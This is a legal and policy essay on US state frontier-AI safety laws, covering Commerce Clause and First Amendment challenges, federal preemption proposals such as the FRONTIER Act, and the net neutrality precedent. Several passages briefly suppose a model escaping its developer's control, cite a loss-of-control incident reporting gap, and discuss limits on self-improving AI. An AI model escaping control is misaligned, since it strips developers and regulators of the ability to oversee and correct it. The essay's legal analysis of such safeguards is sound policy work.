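The frontier-AI laws should pass the discrimination test easily. Their thresholds for computing power and revenue apply to developers wherever they are based. Most of the companies SB 53 covers have their headquarters in California, so its burden falls most heavily on the state's own industry. New York and Illinois mostly regulate companies based elsewhere, but so did California's pork law, which the Supreme Court let stand. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* concludes that none of the significant state AI laws it considers discriminates. The remaining question is whether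 the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily.

Writing and updating a safety framework takes staff time. In the pork case, the producers estimated that compliance would raise their production costs by about 9 percent. For a developer that spends $500 million a year, a comparable increase would be about $45 million. A published document seems unlikely to cost that much, especially for companies that already had one. Following the framework could cost more than writing it, because it governs how staff test and secure models in every state. But each company decides what its framework promises and can change it if it proves too expensive.

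**An incident report** is even less burdensome. The requirement reaches further beyond the state, because a developer might have to tell California about something that happened in a data centre in Texas. But it does not change what anyone may do in Texas, and a model that escapes control there could harm Californians.

The audit is the most intrusive duty. From 2028, an auditor hired to meet Illinois's requirement will examine work done mainly in San Francisco. One audit a year is probably still a modest cost for a company with revenue above $500 million. If ten states each required their own auditor, with different rules on what the auditor may see, a developer would have a much stronger constitutional claim.

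The pork producers challenged a ban on selling their product, whereas none of these duties keeps a model off the market. But Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California. SB 53's duties apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, and its definitions do not require a sale in California. A developer with no customers, staff or computers there could argue that the state had no authority to regulate it. No large developer is in that position for now, since all of them sell to Californians. California courts also presume that the state's statutes do not reach conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly meant them to.

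### The patchwork argument

President Trump's executive order complained of "50 discordant" state standards. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the free-market R Street Institute, counts more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which over 180 passed. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that some state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that far outweigh their local benefits.

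Most of those 180 laws have nothing to do with frontier safety, so we can infer little about SB 53 from the total. A court would also want to know whether the laws conflict, which we cannot tell from their number. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that conflicted with one in Arkansas. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver going from one state to the other would have had to stop and change them.

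The three frontier laws do not conflict as the mudguard rules did, because their texts nearly match and a developer can comply with all of them at once. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most ambitious ones failed. Copying an existing law therefore helps a bill pass and also helps defend it in court.

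The match could weaken over time. New York's new office can write regulations, and California's legislators are considering stricter bills. If New York required developers to publish a risk threshold that another state ordered them to keep secret for security reasons, the patchwork argument would become serious. Differences in strictness would support the argument less, because a company can usually meet the strictest rule.

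### Why a duty to disclose raises a speech question

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so a law that orders a company to publish something regulates its speech. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI set out the three standards that courts apply to such laws.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

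Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which roughly means speech about a sale. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a law restricting such speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome.

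The result therefore often depends on whether a court considers a disclosure commercial and uncontroversial, and courts have recently narrowed both categories. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required at crisis pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion. Courts have since struck down warnings about cancer risks from glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risks. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about radiation from phones carried in pockets.

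### X Corp. and the content-moderation reports

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether the company's terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and include any definitions. It also had to give figures on the posts the company had flagged in each category. Legislators later added drug distribution to the categories. Penalties ran up to $15,000 per violation per day.

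X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith wrote that the reports were not commercial speech because they made companies express views on politically charged subjects. When California said that it wanted only transparency, Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He gave the example of a law that forced a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations, which would not be commercial speech even if some customers cared about them.

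Under strict scrutiny, the state had the less restrictive option of asking whether a company moderated a type of content, without making it publish a definition. The judges did not rule on the parts of the report that did not use these categories, or on the separate duty to post terms of service, which X Corp. had not raised on appeal. California later settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

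A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a different California duty that looks more like a safety framework. It required online services to assess the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court said this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

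### xAI and the training-data law

The Ninth Circuit is now considering xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and, unlike SB 53, has no size threshold. xAI argues that it compels speech, is too vague, and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation.

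On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He found that the summaries the law requires are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. xAI said the law's real purpose was to eliminate bias. Bernal noted that the language about bias came from a union group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute was aimed at influencing a model's outputs.

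The ruling left California in a weaker position than the result suggests. Bernal might have been inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once there was more evidence.

On appeal, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that often opposes government control of speech, took the state's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that laws requiring accurate information about products deserve relaxed review. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's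 lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### What this means for published safety frameworks

SB 53's frameworks fall somewhere between AB 2013's data summaries and AB 587's reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. A framework includes some facts, such as whether the company uses outside evaluators, but it must also state the developer's thresholds for deciding that a model has become dangerous, which are judgments. A developer could argue that California is making it define "catastrophic risk" in public, just as it made X Corp. define hate speech.

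California has a decent answer. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, but nobody disputes that killing fifty people is a harm. They do disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how likely AI is to cause such a disaster, and a developer would cite the weedkiller case to argue that this makes the subject controversial. But in that case California wanted companies to pass on a warning they thought was false, whereas a developer that considers the risks negligible can say so in its SB 53 framework. The *NetChoice* ruling is also less threatening than it first appears, because it concerned harm from lawful content that other people had posted, while SB 53 is concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

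The commercial-speech argument is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use. No one buys them, so consumers' need for information cannot justify the disclosure. SB 53 still requires the public framework to cover them.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could point to a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have more trouble showing that the law is narrowly tailored. A developer could argue that confidential filings would protect the public just as well, and that SB 53 already accepts them for assessments of internal use. California could reply that publication lets outsiders check what companies say, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. No regulator has yet shown that it would catch what outsiders catch.

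The other duties look safer. Incident reports are mostly factual and go to a government office in confidence, much as companies already report workplace accidents. An auditor's finding on whether a developer followed its own procedures is also fairly factual, although a company would dislike publishing a bad one. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. That comparison helps the states, because courts have applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, even though a reason is closer to an opinion than to a fact.

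The framework matters most, however, because without it a state would have few promises to enforce.

Courts in New York and Illinois need not follow the Ninth Circuit, and the precedent in New York is more favorable to the state. In 2009 the Second Circuit used the lenient test to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, although nobody had accused the restaurants of deception. A developer that wanted to challenge safety-framework requirements would probably prefer to sue in California. xAI, which has already challenged AI laws in three states, is the most likely plaintiff.

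### A rule on how models may be trained

None of the three frontier laws restricts how developers train models. If a state went further and capped the computing power used to train any one model, the constitutional risk would depend mainly on where the cap applied.

A state's cap on AI training within its borders would be ordinary local regulation, like a limit on factory emissions. It would probably survive a constitutional challenge but achieve little, because developers could rent computers in another state.

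The state could instead ban the sale, within its borders, of any model trained above the cap. Such a ban would work like Proposition 12, so its effect on training elsewhere would not be enough to defeat it. Kevin Frazier, a critic of state AI laws, argues in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, that *Pork Producers* should not extend this far, because training two frontier models costs far more than building new pens for the Californian market. He has a point about the cost, but a developer could also sell that state a smaller model, which most developers already make. His argument would be stronger against a rule on research methods, such as a ban on using AI to design its successors, because every later model might descend from the banned work.

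I think the harder problem for a sales ban is showing a local benefit. If a model sold in Nevada helped someone release a pathogen, Californians would be no safer because they couldn't buy it. The ban would protect them mainly by leading developers to train their models differently for everyone. To defend the law under *Pike*, the state would have to point to its effects on the rest of the country, which are the same effects the challenger calls a burden.

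Finally, the state could apply its cap to all training, anywhere, by any company that does business there, including training for models the company never sells in the state. A court would be most likely to intervene against this version. It would resemble the Illinois takeover law in Gorsuch's footnote, although a company that does business in the state has some connection to it. According to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*, the dissenters in *Pork Producers* were troubled by a rule that forces compliance even on producers who do not want to sell in the state, and this cap would do so explicitly. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier has since proposed a new constitutional test for state laws that cut the public off from important technologies. No court has adopted the test, and the proposal suggests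 that Frazier does not think the existing tests are enough.

The First Amendment would matter much less, since a cap on computing power does not compel speech. A developer might claim that training a model is expression, but a limit that ignores what the model learns would probably face no more than intermediate scrutiny. A ban on particular training material, such as virology papers, would be treated differently because it would regulate content.

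A state that replaces disclosure rules with training limits avoids a First Amendment objection but raises one under the dormant Commerce Clause. Senator Becker's bill in California contains both kinds of rule, so a developer could raise both objections.

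## What an act of Congress would change

The FCC could not stop California's net neutrality law because Congress had not given it that power. Congress does not need such a grant, because its power over interstate commerce plainly covers selling AI models across the country. If Congress itself had barred states from adopting net neutrality rules, California would almost certainly have lost *Bonta*.

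Judges would still have to decide which state laws the statute covers. Courts have developed ways of interpreting phrases common in older preemption statutes, according to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Judges would not have that help if Congress used unfamiliar wording.

Congress also has to write a statute that applies to private companies. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. A statute that regulates AI developers and frees them from state rules on the same subject would easily meet this requirement. A bare ban on state AI laws looks more like the betting statute, but a court would probably read it as giving developers a right to operate free of those laws. The Court said in *Murphy* that Congress could forbid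 states to regulate air fares because that ban in effect gave airlines a right to set their own.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Congress can displace state law to different degrees. Illinois, for example, will require an independent audit every year. If Congress passed a law requiring one every two years, the Illinois requirement might or might not survive, depending on how much state law Congress chose to displace.

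If the federal rule requiring an audit every two years were a floor, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, but a state that required one only every five years would have to follow the federal schedule. If the rule were a ceiling, no state could require more than Congress did, so developers would need an audit only every two years, even in Illinois.

Congress could impose a moratorium that bars states from regulating for a set period, without adopting any rules of its own. Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement, and developers would have no legal duty to undergo audits until the ban ended.

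### Congress and net neutrality after 2018

Members of both parties tried to replace the FCC's repeal with a statute. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress undo a recent agency rule by simple majorities. The House, then under Republican control, never voted on it. Democrats won the House that November and in April 2019 passed the Save the Internet Act by 232 votes to 190. The act would have restored the 2015 rules, but Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, declared it dead on arrival. Democrats introduced another bill in 2022, when they controlled both chambers and the White House, but neither chamber voted on it.

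In December 2017, Marsha Blackburn, then a Republican House member from Tennessee, proposed a compromise bill that would have banned blocking and throttling, allowed paid prioritization, and barred states from writing their own rules. It never left committee.

Neither side seems to have needed a deal enough to make one. Supporters of net neutrality could hope for stricter rules from a future FCC, and from late 2018 they had California's law. The industry had the repeal and was suing the states. Without a deal, the companies had no federal statute expressly barring state net neutrality rules when those lawsuits reached the appeals courts.

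### Attempts to preempt state AI laws

Supporters of preemption first asked the states to give up nearly all their power to regulate AI and offered no federal rules in return. They have since proposed preempting less state law and adding some federal rules.

| Proposal | State laws it would bar | For how long | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Ten years, later five | None |
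| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws that put "undue burdens" on AI, and rules on AI development | Not specified | Mainly child safety |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years | Safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders |

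The House put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules limit it to matters that affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a condition on new BEAD broadband money. Senators also cut the term from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws still at stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

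On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Blackburn, by then a senator, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, and Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once it was certain to lose. The timing of the vote mattered for the frontier laws because Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until that September.

Republicans tried again in November to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. House leaders were considering the idea by 17 November, and Trump endorsed it the next day, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), opponents in Congress objected that there were "no meaningful federal protections in place". The final bill left preemption out, and Trump signed his executive order that December.

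The White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations on 20 March 2026. They would preempt state laws that impose an "undue burden" on AI, a phrase from the dormant Commerce Clause cases. Under the *Pike* test, judges in those cases weigh the burden against the law's benefits to the state, but Just Security points out that the White House version leaves out the benefits. A law like SB 53 could pass the constitutional test and still be preempted because it slowed AI companies down slightly. The plan would also stop states from regulating AI development at all, or from penalizing developers when someone else misuses their models. The technology industry welcomed the plan, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom it.

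Senators were working on bills of their own. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a draft by Blackburn that would override conflicting state laws. Jung, a lawyer at the free-market think tank TechFreedom, thinks a second bill, by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, could displace state laws without mentioning them. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation help agencies develop voluntary best practices, and he expects those agencies to end up occupying the whole field. That seems unlikely, because no one would have to follow the practices.

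The first serious proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to a commentary from the research institute LawAI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that their draft, released on 4 June, borrowed many of its safety provisions from the state laws. The draft would bar states from regulating model development for three years, but it would leave general laws and ordinary lawsuits for damages in place, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

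It was unclear whether publishing a safety framework counts as "development". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says only that the language could preempt them.

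The draft drew opposition from several sides. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. State lawmakers feared losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

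### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take

Obernolte and Trahan returned with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees on 23 July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the general ban on regulating development. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

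- telling anyone how they manage and test for catastrophic risks
- undergoing audits or other outside checks of that work
- reporting safety incidents to a government

These make up most of what the state frontier laws require, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The sponsors narrowed the ban's scope but gave it no expiry date.

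In return, developers would face federal rules that are stricter than the state ones in several respects. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a compliance audit every year. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which no state requires. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

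The FRONTIER Act would also fix the main weakness that the Hugging Face hack exposed in the state laws. Those laws count loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The bill has no such condition, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the hack under it.

States would keep a share of enforcement. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. Residents of states with no frontier law would clearly be better protected. Californians would lose a state law that their legislature can amend and be covered instead by a federal law that only Congress can change.

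The section exempts general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for the people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and a state's own purchasing. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on general laws against public nuisance and deception, so it should survive. SB 53's protection of whistleblowers against retaliation probably would too, because it isn't in any of the three preempted areas. The purchasing exception would let a state do roughly what Oregon did for net neutrality, by refusing to buy AI from a developer that has not passed a stricter audit.

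General laws may protect people less than they appear to. Just Security describes AI companies telling legislators that existing law already covers their products, then arguing in court that it doesn't. In lawsuits over suicides, for example, chatbot developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and therefore not covered by product-liability law.

Section 9 of the bill would block the mildest parts of California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, the monthly reports and the independent evaluators who verify them. The act's limit on the computing power used for self-improving AI and its power to restrict a model's release are by far the most intrusive measures any state is considering, but the bill would not expressly preempt them because they are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. Developers could still argue that these measures obstruct the careful procedure Congress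 would have set up for suspending models, or that they violate the dormant Commerce Clause.

**The word "new".** The sponsors clearly mean to displace the three existing laws, and the ban on enforcing as well as adopting state rules fits that aim. But California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because the law is already in force. It could also argue that a duty is new only if it goes beyond what the federal Act requires, in which case the many parts of SB 53 that match the Act would stand. Judges would give the sponsors' summary little weight against the text. With the June draft, Anthropic had asked for a general rule that, according to Jung, would have courts read preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the states' favour. Under that rule, California would have a good chance of winning.

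**The act would leave gaps that states could not fill.** The federal duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds, but section 9 would permanently protect anyone who builds or owns an AI model from state rules in the three areas. Suppose a company with $600 million in annual revenue has trained a frontier model and spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require it to have a yearly audit from 2028. Under the act, Illinois could no longer require that audit, and the company would have spent too little to need the federal one. A company whose model is just below 10^26 operations would have no federal duties at all, and states could not impose any in the three areas.

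The gap could also widen without a vote in Congress. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation, though not lower them, and the limits on the states would not shrink to match.

A provision outside section 9 would also displace state law. It would bar people harmed in a catastrophe from suing the licensed body that had checked the model, under state or federal law, unless that body's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. The sponsors may fear that no one would take on the work without this immunity, but the immunity removes one reason for an auditor to be careful.

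### Who would decide what is "more protective"?

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan called for "floor preemption" in a new summary published on 19 November 2026. State laws more protective than the federal rules would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. This answers Carson's objection to the June draft, and it would close the gaps in coverage of smaller developers if states could also regulate companies that the federal rules leave out. But someone would have to decide whether each state law is more protective, and a law can be stricter than the federal rules in one way and looser in another.

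New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. If a federal rule allowed ten days but counted every loss of control, New York's law would be faster but narrower, and it wouldn't be obvious which protected people better. Comparing the laws provision by provision would help, since a developer could meet the 72-hour deadline when someone is hurt and the ten-day deadline otherwise. A state law that made developers publish detailed security measures would be harder to compare, because it would increase transparency but developers would say it helped thieves.

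Courts could decide these questions one lawsuit at a time. That would be slow, and appeals courts might disagree, as they have on the federal policy of leaving internet services unregulated. Congress could let the Commerce Department decide, which would be quicker. But the current administration has told the department to draw up a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and the next administration might reverse every decision, as happened with Title II.

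A simpler test would let any state law stand if a developer can obey both it and the federal law. This would avoid disputes over what counts as protective, and all three frontier laws would probably meet the test.

A federal floor could also help states defend their laws against dormant Commerce Clause challenges, because Congress may permit state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily. But courts require that permission to be unmistakably clear. A clause stating only that federal law does not preempt stricter rules might not be enough, so Trahan would have to write explicit permission into the bill.

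### After the midterms

Democrats won the November elections and are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

A moratorium with no federal rules looks close to impossible for the next two years. Even under Republican control, Bullock noted, a bill outside the budget process needed seven Democratic senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Democrats can now keep such a bill from reaching a vote. But to pass a bill of their own, they will need Republican votes to reach 60, and a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard can veto it. Net neutrality is a discouraging precedent, since Democrats could not get a statute even with their own president in office.

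That leaves a bargain with supporters of preemption, who want one set of rules across the country. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The White House also wants to protect developers from some lawsuits and to avoid creating a new regulator. A federal floor would give these supporters little, because a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

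Opponents want substantive federal rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock proposes that Congress roughly match preemption to what it regulates. If Congress requires developers to publish safety information, it could preempt state laws on that subject, but it should leave other state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this for the largest companies but not for smaller ones.

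Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bigger exchange. Their bill would have overridden state laws, but it would also have required developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and let the federal government block unsafe ones. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

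H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce a new version. The New York and Illinois laws take effect that same month.

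## How well net neutrality predicts the outcome for frontier AI

If frontier AI follows the course that net neutrality took, four things should happen:

1. No federal agency will hold power over frontier-AI safety.
2. Courts will therefore leave the state laws standing.
3. Developers will follow the strictest state rule nationwide.
4. Following it will change what they do.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the whole forecast is less certain than any part of it. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 41 percent of the time. The broadband cases are good evidence about agencies and courts. They offer one clear example of national compliance, AT&T's free-data offer, and little evidence that state rules changed how companies ran their networks.

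### Whether the federal government stays out

No agency can currently order a frontier developer to adopt safety measures. That leaves the states an opening like the one they kept in broadband after 2018, because Congress never passed a broadband statute. But the federal government has already started to act on frontier models, for reasons that never arose with broadband. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. It settled in June for a voluntary scheme. On 12 June, however, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

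That directive was a binding use of federal power over a frontier model. But export controls govern who may obtain a technology, while the state laws cover how developers test models and what they publish about them. The two could conflict if a state made a developer publish controlled technical details, but SB 53 avoids this by letting developers redact whatever federal law requires them to withhold.

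Congress is the bigger threat to the first step. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had divided power with the states over earlier technologies. They found that Congress usually overrode state law for one of three reasons: conflicting rules were breaking up a national industry, one state was in effect setting policy for the others, or the subject needed federal expertise. Congress typically replaced the state laws with a federal rule and rarely took over a whole policy area. It was most likely to act after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before they were entrenched, when companies feared more state rules more than a single federal one.

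Food labels are a precedent for such a bargain. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labelling laws, and manufacturers asked Congress to override them. President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted the need, and state leaders expected weak federal rules. The administration changed its mind after members of Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act would give states a similar role by letting their attorneys general sue under it.

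Congress can also quickly override a single state's law. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. No other state had such a law in force, but about half had similar proposals pending. Most experts thought the foods posed no extra risk.

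Broadband met few of these conditions. The state net neutrality rules resembled one another and broadband companies hoped to defeat them in court, so the companies had less reason to accept a federal deal. Frontier AI meets more of the conditions. Developers sell the same models across the country, federal agencies have relevant security expertise, and a bill with substantial duties has sponsors from both parties. But the state AI laws don't conflict, because New York and Illinois copied California, and this removed one of the usual reasons for Congress to step in.

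A much stricter state law could bring that reason back. Senator Becker's bill, which would limit the computing power developers use for self-improving AI, could provoke the kind of reaction Vermont did, especially if other large states introduced copies. Its supporters would have a better case than Vermont had, because many experts think self-improving AI is dangerous.

Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote before California enacted SB 53. They judged the threat of conflicting state laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized", which is still about right. They also thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development. But most of their examples come from technologies on which Congress did act, so the examples are more useful for predicting what a federal statute would look like than whether Congress will pass one. The closest precedent for a moratorium is the 1978 airline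 law, which barred state rules on fares and cut back federal ones, but the federal government continued to regulate air safety.

The first step will probably hold through 2027, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president dislikes regulation. The prediction is much less certain after that. A serious accident could change the politics within weeks.

### Lawsuits without the industry

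The word "therefore" in the second step is too strong. The state laws could survive even if an agency gained power over frontier safety, because Congress might set only a minimum standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three laws let developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, and that Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

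Courts could also strike down the frontier laws if no federal agency has power to regulate AI. Preemption was the industry's main argument against SB 822, so the FCC's lack of authority decided most of the case. But the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act under the Equal Protection Clause, and that kind of challenge doesn't depend on federal AI policy. Against the frontier laws, the obvious alternative to preemption is a compelled-speech claim. Such claims were a minor worry for net neutrality because a ban on blocking traffic doesn't make a company say anything.

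Such a claim would mainly threaten the public safety frameworks, so the second step may only partly come true, with courts upholding some duties and striking down others.

State frontier-AI laws have met less resistance from the companies they cover than California's net neutrality law did in 2018. Broadband companies sued over SB 822 within days, but no developer has sued over SB 53. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits, while trade groups such as NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it.

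The developers' support for these laws affects the evidence as well as the politics. A challenger who says that a law burdens interstate commerce has to show how much it costs, and the developers have those figures. The Justice Department could sue without their help, but it would be arguing that the laws cripple companies that have publicly supported them. xAI might be more willing to testify.

Developers have mostly backed laws that require what they already do, and a stricter law might lead the same companies to sue. Even a weak lawsuit can delay enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce its Act against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. California made a similar concession on SB 822.

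States can also give up without a ruling. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits President Trump's December 2025 order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. This is doubtful for Texas's main AI law, because Fu and Phillips-Robins report that legislators had already narrowed the bill when they passed it in June 2025, six months before the order. The order did not stop New York or Illinois.

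### One model for every state

A broadband provider can apply different rules at different addresses, as AT&T did when it withdrew its home internet service only from New York. A frontier developer trains one model for everyone, so it can't easily offer a safely trained version in California and a different one in Texas.

Several commentators therefore already treat the state laws as national. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws together have created a "de facto national compliance standard". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reaches the same conclusion about SB 53 alone, because most major AI companies operate in California. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, and compares this to companies that applied the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, worldwide. These views are inferences from how the market works. Two older Californian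 laws offer evidence of whether companies behave this way.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that the state's vehicle-emission standards and consumer-privacy laws "effectively became national benchmarks". That is too simple for both.

California issued the first limits on car emissions in the United States in the early 1960s. The industry opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. A few years later New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits, and the industry asked for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California apply for a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers learned they could tolerate two standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country, but not more.

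For years carmakers sold "California cars" and "49-state cars" with different pollution equipment, so they did not follow California's rules nationwide. The rules spread mostly because Congress decided in 1977 that other states could adopt them, and more than a dozen did. California also needs a federal waiver to set its own standards, and in June 2025 Congress cancelled the waiver for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

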